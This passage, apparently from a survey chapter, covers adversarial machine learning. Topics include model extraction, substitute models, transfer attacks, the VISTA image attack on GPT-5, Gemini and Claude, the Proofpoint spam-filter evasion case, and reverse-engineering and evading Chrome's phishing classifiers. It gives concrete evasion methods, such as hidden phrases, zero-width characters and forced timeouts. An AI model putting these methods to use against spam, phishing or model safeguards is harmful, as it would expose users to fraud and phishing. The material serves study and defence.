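In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attack still did far better than those that used labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because it gives more leaves the same score. For most of the trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to seriously weaken the attack.

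Extracting a model takes many more queries when the scores are removed. A precise score gives the attacker an equation, whereas a label shows only which side of the decision boundary the input is on. The attacker therefore has to collect many labelled inputs and train a copy on them, preferably choosing inputs for which the current copy's predictions are least certain. The table compares the average number of queries Tramèr and colleagues used.

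| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% |

An attacker who saw only labels therefore needed 20 to 100 times as many queries. Choosing the inputs carefully hardly helped with the neural networks. Even so, 108,200 queries would have cost about $11 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the attack would save money for someone who only wanted predictions, but thought it could be worthwhile for someone trying to evade an intrusion detector.

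Withholding scores hinders extraction more than it hinders the gradient estimates of the previous section, where an attacker at the boundary needed only about 1.6 times as many probes without scores. But the attacker may not need such a good copy.

### Training a substitute

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described the best-known way to make a rough copy in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). It needs only labels, and the attacker doesn't have to know the target's architecture. It works like this:

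1. The attacker collects a small set of suitable inputs, such as 100 pictures of digits, and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker picks an architecture and trains a substitute on these labels.
3. For each picture x with label y, the attacker makes a new one, x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's score for y and λ is a small step. The new pictures vary in the directions to which the substitute is most sensitive.
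4. The target labels the new pictures, and the attacker adds them to the set and trains the substitute again. The set doubles each time, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.
5. The attacker makes adversarial examples for the substitute with a white-box method, such as the fast gradient sign method, and sends them to the target.

After 6,400 queries to a digit classifier hosted by the startup MetaMind, 84% of the examples made on the substitute fooled the target. Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression substitutes and only 800 queries each, with success rates of 96% and 89%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the targets were small digit classifiers that the researchers had trained through the services. But the attacks showed that an attacker could fool a remote model without access to its weights,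 training data or scores.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, this method was meant to produce substitutes that agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs, yet most adversarial examples still transferred to the target.

A copy's agreement with the target differs from its accuracy on the task. Suppose a spam message is at (0.5, 1.2). The filter computes 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and wrongly lets it through. A rival filter with weights (3, −1) computes 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 and correctly blocks it. The rival is more accurate on this message but is a worse copy, because a spammer who practised on it would throw away a message that the real filter accepts. To get past the original, the spammer needs a copy that makes the same mistakes, even though someone who wanted a free spam filter would prefer the rival.

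The same distinction applies to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Rivals also use distillation to copy the abilities of large language models, and they may not care whether the copy shares the original's mistakes.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Transfer means that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. It happens in the running example because any two working spam filters will probably have weights with the same signs, so a change that lowers one filter's score will lower the other's too.

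With many inputs, a substitute can be wrong about a large share of the signs and still be useful. Suppose the target has n weights of equal size m, and the substitute has the right sign for a share p of them. Moving every input by ε in the direction the substitute suggests changes the target's sum by

εmn(2p − 1).

If the substitute gets every sign right (p = 1), the change has its full white-box effect, and if it gets only half right (p = 0.5), the right and wrong moves cancel. With 10,000 inputs and 60% of the signs right, the effect is a fifth of the white-box effect, but still 20 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. The attacker can make up the difference by using a change five times as large as a white-box attacker would need, provided nobody notices or objects to a change that big.

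Many attacks fail to transfer because the attacker stops too soon. Suppose the spammer's substitute has weights (1, −1). Moving both measurements by 0.26 gets the message past this copy, since 0.74 − 0.76 = −0.02. The real filter computes 1.48 − 0.76 = 0.72 and blocks the message. The change was in the right direction but too small; a change of 0.6 would have worked. If the spammer had practised on the stricter filter with weights (3, −1), they would have needed to move both measurements by more than 0.625, which would have easily passed the real filter.

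Deep networks are less predictable than this, partly because two networks can rely on different parts of the same image. A substitute similar to the target doesn't always work best. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021), in *AMEBA*, attacked spam filters using a linear substitute. They expected the attacks to transfer best to logistic regression, which is also linear, but the attacks transferred noticeably better to large collections of decision trees. An attacker can reliably find out whether an example transfers only by sending it to the target. Examples may also transfer to the operator's next version, since it is another model trained for the same task.

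Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than forcing just any wrong answer. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, an attacker who wants any error needs only one of the 999 wrong classes to score higher than the right one, while an attacker who wants a chosen label needs that class to score higher than all 999 others. Even if the attacker achieves this on the substitute, the attack can fail on the target if the target scores any one of those classes differently. An altered photograph of a castle may therefore fool both models but get a different wrong label from each.

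One remedy is to attack several substitutes at once, because a change that pushes all of them towards the same wrong answer is less likely to depend on a quirk of any single model.

### Transfer to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

Recent attackers often skip copying the model, because they can download capable models that other people have trained. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used public models to attack GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three commercial language models that accept images. They tried to alter a picture so that the model would describe a different picture they had chosen. In one example, all three models described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

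The attack, called VISTA, first looks for the parts of the picture that most affect a model's description. It covers a small area with a grey patch and sends a model three prompts. One asks for a neutral description, another tests whether the model detects the content the attacker wants, and the last pushes the model towards that content. VISTA does this for 40 patches and also requests one description of the uncovered picture, for a total of 121 queries. It uses the answers to map where changes are likely to matter most.

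VISTA then alters the picture using eight public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers describing its content. With white-box access to all eight, it adjusts the picture over 300 steps until the encoders produce similar numbers for it and the chosen picture. The map determines where the largest changes go. No colour value changes by more than 16 of its 255 levels, or about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1.

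The attack has two versions. The local version puts the 121 questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own computer, and sends the commercial model nothing until the altered picture is ready. The direct version puts the questions to the commercial model itself. Both versions use the encoders for the rest of the attack. The table shows success rates on 100 pairs of pictures for both versions and for two earlier attacks that use public encoders without questions.

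| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, local version | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, direct version | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Price of the direct version's queries, per picture | $0.15 | $0.21 | $0.21 |

The direct version took about nine minutes per picture and the local version about six, with no fees for queries. Stopping the local version early cut its time to a little over three minutes and lowered each of its success rates by one percentage point.

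Querying the target itself gained only four to six points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 pairs. An attacker therefore loses little by using the local copy. Limiting or monitoring queries is then of little help to the operator, because the first query may already contain the finished attack.

Claude was much harder to fool with the earlier attacks, which suggests its image processing differs more from that of the public encoders. Claude lost much of this protection once the attacker had the map, even when the map came from Qwen3-VL. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the map made hardly any difference.

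An attack that refined pictures using gradients estimated from the commercial models' outputs succeeded at most 3% of the time, with about 800 queries per picture. The efficient query attacks on image classifiers rely on a label that changes at a definite boundary. A written description has no such boundary, so public models are more useful to an attacker here.

The high success rates depend on fairly large changes. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cut the limit from 16 levels to 8, the direct version's success rate fell to 82% on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude. At 4 levels, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

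The success rates also depend on a generous standard. An automatic judge scored how closely the model's descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures matched, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.3 or more counted as success. Three human raters mostly agreed with it for the local version. But with a threshold of 0.7, the direct version's success rates would be 45%, 40% and 11%. The model's descriptions of that version's altered pictures contained at least one of three keywords for the chosen content in 78% to 91% of cases, but all three in only 13% to 22%. The attacker can usually get the model to describe something roughly like the chosen content, but has much less control over the details.

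### Dividing queries between copying and attacking

Public substitutes exist for models that classify photographs, but often not for a bank's fraud detector or a company's spam filter. In those cases the attacker has to train a substitute and decide how many queries to use for training. More training queries give a better copy but leave fewer for attacks.

Calzavara and colleagues tested their attack, AMEBA, with a budget of 1,000 label-only queries. It uses the first 100 to train a basic substitute for the target model, then chooses before each query whether to train or attack. To train, it sends the target a new input and retrains the substitute using the label it returns. To attack, it alters an input until it fools the substitute, then sends the result to the target.

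AMEBA treats the choice between attacking the target and training the substitute like a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. It counts the successes S and failures F of each action, with both counts starting at 1. An attack succeeds if it fools the target, and a training query succeeds if it improves the substitute's accuracy in predicting the target's labels. Before each query, AMEBA draws a random estimate of each action's success rate from a Beta(S, F) distribution, which centres on S/(S + F) and narrows as the counts grow. It then takes the action with the higher estimate. It tends to choose training early on and shifts to attacks once further training stops helping.

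Calzavara and colleagues compared AMEBA with 15 fixed plans, which used 100 to 800 queries for training and the rest for attacks. The table shows the number of successful attacks by AMEBA and by the best fixed plan. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which plan would do best. The limit is on the total distance an input could move, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Target | Limit | Best fixed plan | AMEBA |
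|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Random forest | 0.10 | 245 | 395 |
| Spam | Random forest | 0.15 | 462 | 560 |
| Spam | Logistic regression | 0.10 | 186 | 326 |
| Wine quality | Random forest | 0.20 | 230 | 241 |
| Genetic sequences | Random forest | 0.10 | 290 | 411 |

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Against the spam forest, about 80% of AMEBA's attacks transferred, compared with about 90% for the best fixed plan, but AMEBA sent many more attacks.

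Much of AMEBA's advantage came from retrying inputs. When it can't find an alteration that fools the substitute, it returns the input to the queue and tries it later on an improved substitute. Failed attempts on the substitute use no queries. Without retries, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed plan against the tree-based spam filters.

In the first row of the table, AMEBA needed about 2.5 queries per success, including those used for training. The best direct attack on commercial image services needed about 20 per picture. The comparison is loose, because these spam filters use 54 numbers per message and image classifiers use many thousands, but it shows the benefit of reusing one copy for hundreds of attacks. An attacker with only one input to disguise would not get this benefit. The spam experiments also changed only the numbers that describe a message, so a real spammer would still have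 to write an email that produced those numbers.

### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security used a copied model to attack Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial spam filter that scans companies' incoming mail. They presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference and published their code. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes how the code trains a "copy-cat" model on sets of emails with Proofpoint's scores.

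Proofpoint's software added the scores to each email's headers, the lines of technical information that most mail programs hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could get scores for their own emails by sending them to addresses that didn't exist. If a customer's system passed such an email through the filter to its own mail server, the server would be unable to deliver it and would return a bounce message that included the score headers.

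The headers contained several scores. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, an online record of the case, reports that the researchers used correlations to choose one called "mlxlogscore", which usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. Then they searched this copy for the words that most affected its predictions. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. Using these lists, they wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real system, without needing Proofpoint's exact weights.

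The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, listed the problem in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, says an attacker could use the copy to write emails that "receive preferable scores", with the goal of delivering malicious messages. *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the researchers' emails went undetected.

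Proofpoint accepted that the problem affected all versions of Email Protection, but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It mainly argued that the researchers had modelled the wrong number, because "mlxlogscore" was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. The company also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers used a second engine that updated its scoring in real time and scored messages differently for each recipient. Scores collected from one address would therefore be a poor guide to how the system would treat the same message at another.

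The point about the interim score is strong, because a better interim score need not change the final decision. None of these accounts gives the number of malicious emails that reached an inbox, so AVID's statement that they went undetected is hard to assess. The five-minute updates are less reassuring, because new rules can block a particular campaign quickly but don't necessarily change which words the model associates with spam. Proofpoint also gave no figures on how long the copy remained useful. The second engine probably offered better protection, but only to customers who had it.

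Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached their own servers, which would stop the bounce messages. Customers could also turn off the score headers. Proofpoint said that most customers who used the headers did so to see the scores in other systems, and that removing the headers did not make the filter less effective.

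## What happens when the model is shipped to users' devices?

When an operator ships a model to users' devices, an attacker can work from the original instead of rebuilding it from its answers to queries, which often produces an inexact copy.

Operators still ship models to users' phones because users' data stays on the phone, answers arrive faster, the app works without a connection, and the operator needs fewer servers (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, July 2026). *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, compared with 1,341 that called remote models from Google, Amazon or Baidu. The remote models mostly handled speech and language. On-device models did more of the security work, such as checking that a camera was pointed at a live person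 and not a photograph, which 872 of the apps could do.

### Getting the model out of an app

The simplest method is to look through the app's files. An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can unpack, and model files often have recognisable endings such as ".tflite" or sit in a folder called "models". Sun and colleagues built ModelXRay, a tool that looked for these signs and for traces of machine learning libraries in the app's code. It then measured each model file's entropy, or how random its bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary model files usually score between 3.5 and 7.5, while encrypted ones score very close to 8.

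By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unencrypted. On Google Play, about three quarters of the apps with models left them unprotected, compared with about a third on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store. Most of the apps with models came from the Chinese store, so the overall figure mainly reflects its developers' habits. The figure is from 2020, and practice may have changed since.

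Encryption protects the model file, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. The researchers' second tool, ModelXtractor, exploits this by adding code to the running app that intercepts the command for releasing a block of memory. By then the app has decrypted the whole model and finished using it, but usually hasn't erased it. The tool recognises a model by its layer names, or by finding a block of memory exactly as large as the encrypted file.

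Sun and colleagues tried to extract models from 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted them. They triggered the machine learning feature in 29 of the apps and extracted models from 18 of those, or 62%. Many of the other 53 apps required a local phone number or bank account to reach the feature, which would be a smaller obstacle for a local criminal. Developers often license the same model from a specialist company, so extracting the models from these 18 apps exposed 347 apps in total.

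Some developers had added more protection. One loan app encrypted its models and the archive that held them, but the tool still found the decrypted models in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than 1,000 features that the model takes as input. The researchers recovered the list by intercepting the decryption. They had deliberately kept their tools simple to show what a moderately skilled attacker could do. A more skilled attacker could probably extract more, unless the developer used stronger protection such as a trusted execution environment.

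Later tools automate more of the work. DeMistify, which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, extracts the model together with the parts of the app that prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. The attacker can then run the whole feature without working out what form the model's inputs must take.

### Getting the gradients back

An extracted file doesn't immediately give the attacker gradients. Google's TFLite format, which many phone apps use, leaves out the machinery for computing them because a phone only needs the model's answers. To save space, TFLite models also often store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255. The original weight is approximately

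R = (Q − Z) × S,

where Q is the stored number, S is the size of one step, and Z is the stored number that stands for zero. The file includes S and Z because the phone needs them too.

Suppose our spam filter, with weights (2, −1), used S = 0.02 and Z = 128. It would store the weights as 228 and 78. An attacker would recover the weights by calculating (228 − 128) × 0.02 = 2 and (78 − 128) × 0.02 = −1. If a weight fell between two steps, the attacker's value would be off by up to 0.01, which would rarely change its sign.

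For a neural network, the attacker rebuilds the layers in a framework that can compute gradients and fills in the converted weights. REOM automates this by passing the model through ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. Another tool, TIM, also rebuilds the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker then has white-box access and can use the fast gradient sign method or a stronger attack.

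Some attackers can skip the conversion, because many developers start from a public model and retrain part of it for their own task (transfer learning). Smart App Attack identifies the public model behind an app's model, builds a similar model from it, and uses that to make adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues report that it fooled 38 of 53 Android apps (72%). They also describe an attack on iPhone apps that used the apps' Android versions as stand-ins. Protecting a model on one platform may achieve little if the developer ships a closely related model on another.

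### Who supplies the input?

An attacker who has extracted a model must also get the altered input to the victim's copy of it, which Huang and colleagues consider the harder step for most phone apps. They give the example of an app that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Because the user takes the picture, an attacker with a perfect copy of the model would still have to tamper with the photograph or persuade the user to install a modified app. The survey therefore treats access to the model as a realistic assumption and control of the input as a much stronger one.

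This is a good objection when the user is the victim, but sometimes the user is the attacker. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models, and describe how such apps verify an applicant's identity by comparing a short video with the photo on an ID card. A fraudster who applies for a loan in someone else's name holds the phone and chooses what to show the camera. Spam, malware and phishing filters are also exposed, because the attacker writes what they classify and the victim's device receives it in normal use. The number of models researchers can extract is a poor guide to how many apps an attacker could usefully fool.

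Researchers have also paid more attention to protecting these models from theft than from being fooled. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property.

### Chrome's phishing filter in 2016

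The phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser is the best-documented case of a shipped model whose attackers control the input. Phishing pages imitate the login pages of banks and other companies to collect passwords. Chrome compares each page's address with a blocklist from Google's Safe Browsing service, but a new phishing page won't be on the list yet, so the browser also runs a classifier on the pages it loads. This classifier sees the page that the user sees, while a check run from Google's servers may not, because phishing sites often use cloaking, which means recognising visits from security companies and showing them a harmless page.

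In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered Chrome's phishing classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. Chrome is based on Chromium, whose source code is public, but the model isn't part of that code. The browser downloads it from Google and replaces it periodically. The researchers ran Chromium in a debugger and found the function that computes the score by comparing how the browser handled phishing and legitimate pages. They paused the program there and copied the model's weights from memory.

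The model was a logistic regression, like the spam filter, but with 2,130 scoring rules:

log odds = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · Vᵢ,₁ · Vᵢ,₂ · … (for i from 2 to 2,130)

score = sigmoid(log odds)

Each rule after the first has a weight W and between one and four features, such as a phrase in the text, a password box or a link to a certain site. Each feature has a value V from 0 to 1, which is 0 if the page doesn't have the feature. The rule multiplies these values together, so it counts only if the page has all of its features. One rule had a single feature and a weight of 2.52, so a phisher could lower the log odds by up to 2.52 by removing that feature. Another had two features and a weight of −1.27, so a phisher could lower the log odds by 1.27 by adding both at full value.

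If the score reached 0.5 (log odds of zero), the browser sent the page's address to Google's server and blocked the page only if the server confirmed that it was phishing. If the score was lower, the browser treated the page as legitimate without contacting the server. The server may have had a much better classifier that no attacker could inspect, but this didn't help with pages whose addresses the browser never sent.

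### Why hashing the words failed

Google had tried to hide what the rules looked for by storing the model's 1,009 different features as SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 turns any text into a 256-bit number that looks random, and its designers meant it to be impractical to reverse. But anyone can compute the hash of any text, and Chrome had to do this to check a page for phrases. It put "PageTerm=" in front of each candidate phrase, hashed the result, and looked for a match in the model.

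An attacker can do the same with guesses. Guessing works because web pages mostly contain ordinary words and familiar addresses, whereas a random 256-bit key would be infeasible to guess. Liang and colleagues hashed about 8,000 top-level domains, such as "com", and identified 69 features in five minutes. They found 292 phrases in about nine hours using collections of text in seven languages, and 281, many of them the same, in about 16 hours by trying combinations of letters. To save time, they used Chromium's code to work out which words the classifier would process and skipped the rest.

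In all, Liang and colleagues identified 815 of the 1,009 features (80.8%), including 14 read directly from the code. This let them understand 1,807 of the rules completely and another 196 in part. Longer phrases would have been harder to guess by trying every combination of words, but they point out that an attacker could collect candidate phrases from real web pages instead.

The researchers then altered 100 recent phishing pages to fool the model. One method was to add features with negative weights. When they added only phrases, they needed 3.7 per page on average, and they could hide these by giving the text the same colour as the background. The other method was to remove features with positive weights, for example by changing a word from singular to plural. They never had to remove more than five from a page.

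The filter originally gave a fake Chase Bank page a score of 0.9986 (log odds of 6.57). Six hidden phrases lowered the score to 0.28 (log odds of −0.95), an average drop in log odds of about 1.25 per phrase. Both methods got all 100 pages past the filter.

### What the weights added

Four years later, Lei, Chen and colleagues attacked the filter in Chromium 72, which still had 2,130 rules (*Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, 2020). They hashed phrases and addresses from real websites and identified 878 of the 995 features that had to be guessed, in half the time the 2016 attack took to identify 801.

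They also asked how much an attacker needs to know. One version of their attack used the rules and their weights. Another used only the rules, since Google could change the weights often. The third used neither, only the score that Chromium computed after each change the attacker made. The researchers got that score easily by running Chromium on their own computer and adding a line of code that printed it.

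All three versions kept the pages looking exactly the same. The attack broke up a phrase by inserting a zero-width character into the middle of a word. It hid a password box from the filter by using an ordinary text box that turned into a password box when the user clicked on it.

The table shows the average number of features that each version changed on pages that originally scored between 0.9 and 1. The last column covers the 32 pages that a rival product, Bitdefender TrafficLight, recognised as phishing before any changes.

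| What the attack used | Features changed | Pages that passed Chromium's filter | Pages that also passed Bitdefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 1.7 | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 6.9 | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Scores only | 7.5 | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

Hiding the weights, or even the rules, would not have protected this filter. The attacker would only have had to change about seven features instead of two. The version of the attack that used only scores had to add more than 500 invisible elements to each of seven harder pages, but even this took less than a second.

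The attack that used the weights changed pages the least, and none of its pages fooled Bitdefender. It stopped changing a page once the page fooled the model under attack, which was too soon to fool a different filter. The cruder attacks removed more of what makes a page look like phishing to any filter.

Lei and colleagues proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares the structure of each new page with phishing pages that the filter has recently caught. It recognised all 915 altered pages. However, it works only if the filter has recently caught the original page, and an attacker who tests pages on their own computer has no reason to expose the original to anyone else's browser. The filter also missed most unaltered phishing pages. It flagged only 305 of the 3,000 that Lei and colleagues collected, and they used those 305 in their experiments.

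### What Google changed

In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) found three main changes to Chromium's phishing filter between 2019 and April 2023. They read the browser's code, watched its network traffic and tested the filter on phishing pages.

| Change | When | How it reached browsers |
|---|---|---|
| The browser asks Google about each unfamiliar address as the user visits it | September 2019 | In Chrome 79, for users who choose "enhanced protection" |
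| A new version of the rule-based model, with an adjustable threshold | September 2020 | New browser code, plus a model and threshold downloaded from Google |
| A second classifier, which looks at an image of the page | By April 2023 | New browser code, plus a model and thresholds downloaded from Google |

Separating the models from the browser's code lets Google replace weights and thresholds without waiting for users to install a new version of Chrome. As new models arrived, Google changed the threshold for the rule-based model, which had always been 0.5, to 0.9, then to 0.2, and then back to 0.5. But the attacker's browser also downloads each new model, so fast delivery doesn't keep it secret.

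These changes were slow to improve the rule-based model's detection. In May 2020, before the new version, it caught 14% of the phishing pages it classified in one of the researchers' tests and 4% in another. The researchers don't explain the difference. Each time the model changed, they tested it again on 100 new phishing pages, and it still missed most of them.

In the May 2020 test of 300 phishing pages, Chrome failed to classify 34% of them, sometimes because the model hadn't loaded and sometimes because the browser couldn't collect the page's features within its half-second limit. Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that a phisher can deliberately cause a timeout by adding many elements to the page. This requires no knowledge of the weights, and a new model wouldn't stop it.

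### Fooling the image classifier

The image classifier was a more serious obstacle, because a phishing page has to look like the page it imitates. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get past it. Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 × 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 × 224 and gives it to a neural network. The network returns one score for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing, which seem to correspond to imitated companies such as Microsoft or Netflix. If any of the 18 exceeds its threshold, Chrome treats the page as suspicious.

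The researchers found the function that loads the model and copied the model from memory, in case Google had updated the version on disk. It was a TFLite model of about 3 megabytes, so they had to restore its gradients. To do this, they rebuilt it in TensorFlow, Google's full framework, and added a step before and after each layer to convert between whole numbers and decimals. The rebuilt model and the original classified 20 test pages the same way.

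The researchers then used the gradients to alter the 48 × 48 picture, favouring pixels that mattered to the classifier but that people were unlikely to notice. A phisher has to change the full page so that Chrome produces this altered picture when it shrinks the screenshot, because they can't give Chrome the small picture directly.

On a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, each pixel of the small picture covers about 900 pixels of the page. If shrinking averaged them, a phisher who wanted the small pixel three levels darker could darken all 900 by three levels, which would be almost invisible, or 30 of them by 90, which would look like a stain. Miao and colleagues used an optimisation program to find small, evenly spread changes that gave the required result. They laid these changes over the page as a mostly transparent image that let clicks through to the buttons below.

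They tested the attack on 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had caught, and the altered versions all got past it. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average. They also asked 23 computer science students to look for alterations. The students correctly marked an altered area on 34% of the altered pages, and wrongly reported one on 33% of the unaltered pages.

The rule-based model was still running alongside the image classifier, and 20 of the pages had to fool both. Miao and colleagues used the 2016 method of hiding phrases with negative weights in the page, and it still worked. Google had made more work for phishers by adding a second classifier, but it hadn't fixed the weakness in the first.

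Retraining looked more promising. After the researchers trained the image classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it caught all the other 85. However, they had made those pages to fool the old model, and they didn't attack the retrained one or report whether it flagged more legitimate pages. Blurring the screenshot before classification was less effective and caught 92 of the 135.

### What the server check contributed

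All these attacks tested the classifiers in the browser. Miao and colleagues hosted their pages on a local computer and modified Chromium so it would classify them. A real phishing page also has to stay off Google's blocklist, which protects users of Firefox and Safari as well as Chrome.

The browser's classifier is supposed to help build that list. When it flags a page, it sends the address and some of the page's features to Google, whose server assesses the page itself. Liang et al. and Miao et al. both found that Chrome waits for the server to agree before it warns the user. Pourmohamad et al. say in one place that the warning follows directly from the browser's score, and in another that the server decides.

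To test whether these reports led Google to block phishing sites, Pourmohamad and colleagues built harmless imitations of such sites and visited them in Chrome. In May 2020 they left 175 of the sites unreported, so that Google could learn of them only through the browser. After a week, one was on the blocklist. Almost all of the similar sites that they reported directly to Google were on the list in desktop Chrome. The check of unfamiliar addresses made little difference, since it was turned on for 70 of the unreported sites and Google blocked only one of those 70.

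The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2021, and Google acknowledged it and said it was working on improvements. The researchers repeated the test in April 2023 with 245 unreported sites, and the results were much better for ordinary login pages but not for the rest. The table shows how many sites in each group reached the blocklist within a week.

| Type of site | Standard protection | Enhanced protection |
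|---|---|---|
| Login form visible to everyone | 34 of 70 | 23 of 35 |
| Login form, with cloaking | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| No login form at first, for example a QR code | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

The blocklist was slow even for the sites without cloaking. It contained none of them after half an hour, 10% after an hour and 51% after seven days. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research that found 75% of victims reach a phishing page before blocklists stop it. For most of those victims, the only protection would be a warning from their own browser.

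The results for cloaked sites suggest that the server can also cancel out the browser's main advantage. The browser loaded the real login form on these sites, as it did on the others. If Google's server visited the address to confirm the browser's report, it would have received only the harmless page and classified the site as safe. The researchers couldn't observe how the server makes its decisions, but this would explain why Google blocked so few of the cloaked sites.

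Google could rely more on what the browser reports and less on its own visit. This would probably catch more cloaked sites, but the server would be less able to correct the browser's false alarms. The browser might also need to send more information about the pages people visit, which would weaken one of the main reasons for checking pages on the device. Pourmohamad and colleagues are already concerned that when Chrome suspects a user has typed a saved password into a phishing page, it can send Google the page's address and a list of the other sites where the user has the same password, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

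## Can a model on someone else's device stay sealed?

Chrome's phishing classifiers had little protection beyond hashed features. A developer who wants more protection can encrypt the model file, obfuscate the model so its parts are hard to recognise, or run it in an area of the processor that the device's owner can't read.

Encrypting the file protects the model only until the app decrypts it, as Sun and colleagues showed. The other methods try to protect the model while it runs.

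### Hiding a model by obfuscation

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that makes five changes to a TFLite model and the code that runs it.

| Change | What someone inspecting the app finds |
|---|---|
| Renaming | A random name, such as "Tozwyu", in place of each layer's type |
| Moving the weights | No weights in the model file, because they are now in compiled code |
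| False structure | Wrong sizes for the layers' outputs |
| Extra shortcuts | Connections between layers that the program ignores |
| Extra layers | Layers that have no effect on the result |

They applied it to ten models, and none of the outputs changed on 1,000 random inputs. The models ran about 1% slower on average and used about 20% more memory. Each model and its code together grew by 3 to 60 megabytes.

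A year later, mostly the same researchers showed how to undo this protection (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, *DynaMO*, 2024). The app still has to find the code for each layer, which it does by name, and load the true weights before computing with them. Their attack tool inserts code at that point to save the weights. To find the fake layers, it replaces each layer in turn with one that copies its input to its output, and checks whether the model's answer changes. The tool recovered 98.76% of the weights in the same ten models, almost always told real layers from fake ones, and took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

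The researchers then proposed a defence in which the true weights never appear in memory. It multiplies one layer's weights by a secret number a and a later layer's weights by 1/a, so the two changes cancel and the model's scores stay the same. Suppose our spam filter computed h = 2x₁ − x₂ in one layer and multiplied h by 1 in the next. With a = 0.5, the phone would store (1, −0.5) for the first layer and 2 for the next.

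Scaling the weights hides their original values but not the network's input gradients. Two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same input gradients. An attacker who rebuilds the network from the scaled weights can therefore make adversarial examples without finding the scaling factor *a*.

Compiling a model into machine code, so that the app contains no separate model file, has similar limits. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reversed this process by running the compiled program, monitoring its memory, and using a language model to identify what each piece of code did. It recovered nearly identical models from all 88 programs that stored weights at full precision. The models recovered from eight programs with rounded weights were less accurate, averaging 72%, but could still serve as substitute models.

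### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into one that reveals only its inputs and outputs. Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator can exist.

Their proof uses two programs built around long random numbers, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1, which shows that C does not always return 0. Someone who can only query the programs has no code to give D, and would have to guess α to learn the same thing. The full proof combines C and D into one program.

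Barak and colleagues designed these programs to be impossible to hide, and nobody would use one as a spam filter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, their result also covers some circuits whose units add up inputs and compare the total with a threshold, much as simple neural networks do. So no method can hide every network, but it might still be possible to hide a particular trained network. The two-weight filter is a trivial example, because three scored answers already reveal all of it and its code adds nothing. The theorem doesn't settle whether a particular deep network can be hidden, so developers have to judge an obfuscation method by how well it withstands attacks, and the methods above were soon broken.

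### Running the model in protected hardware

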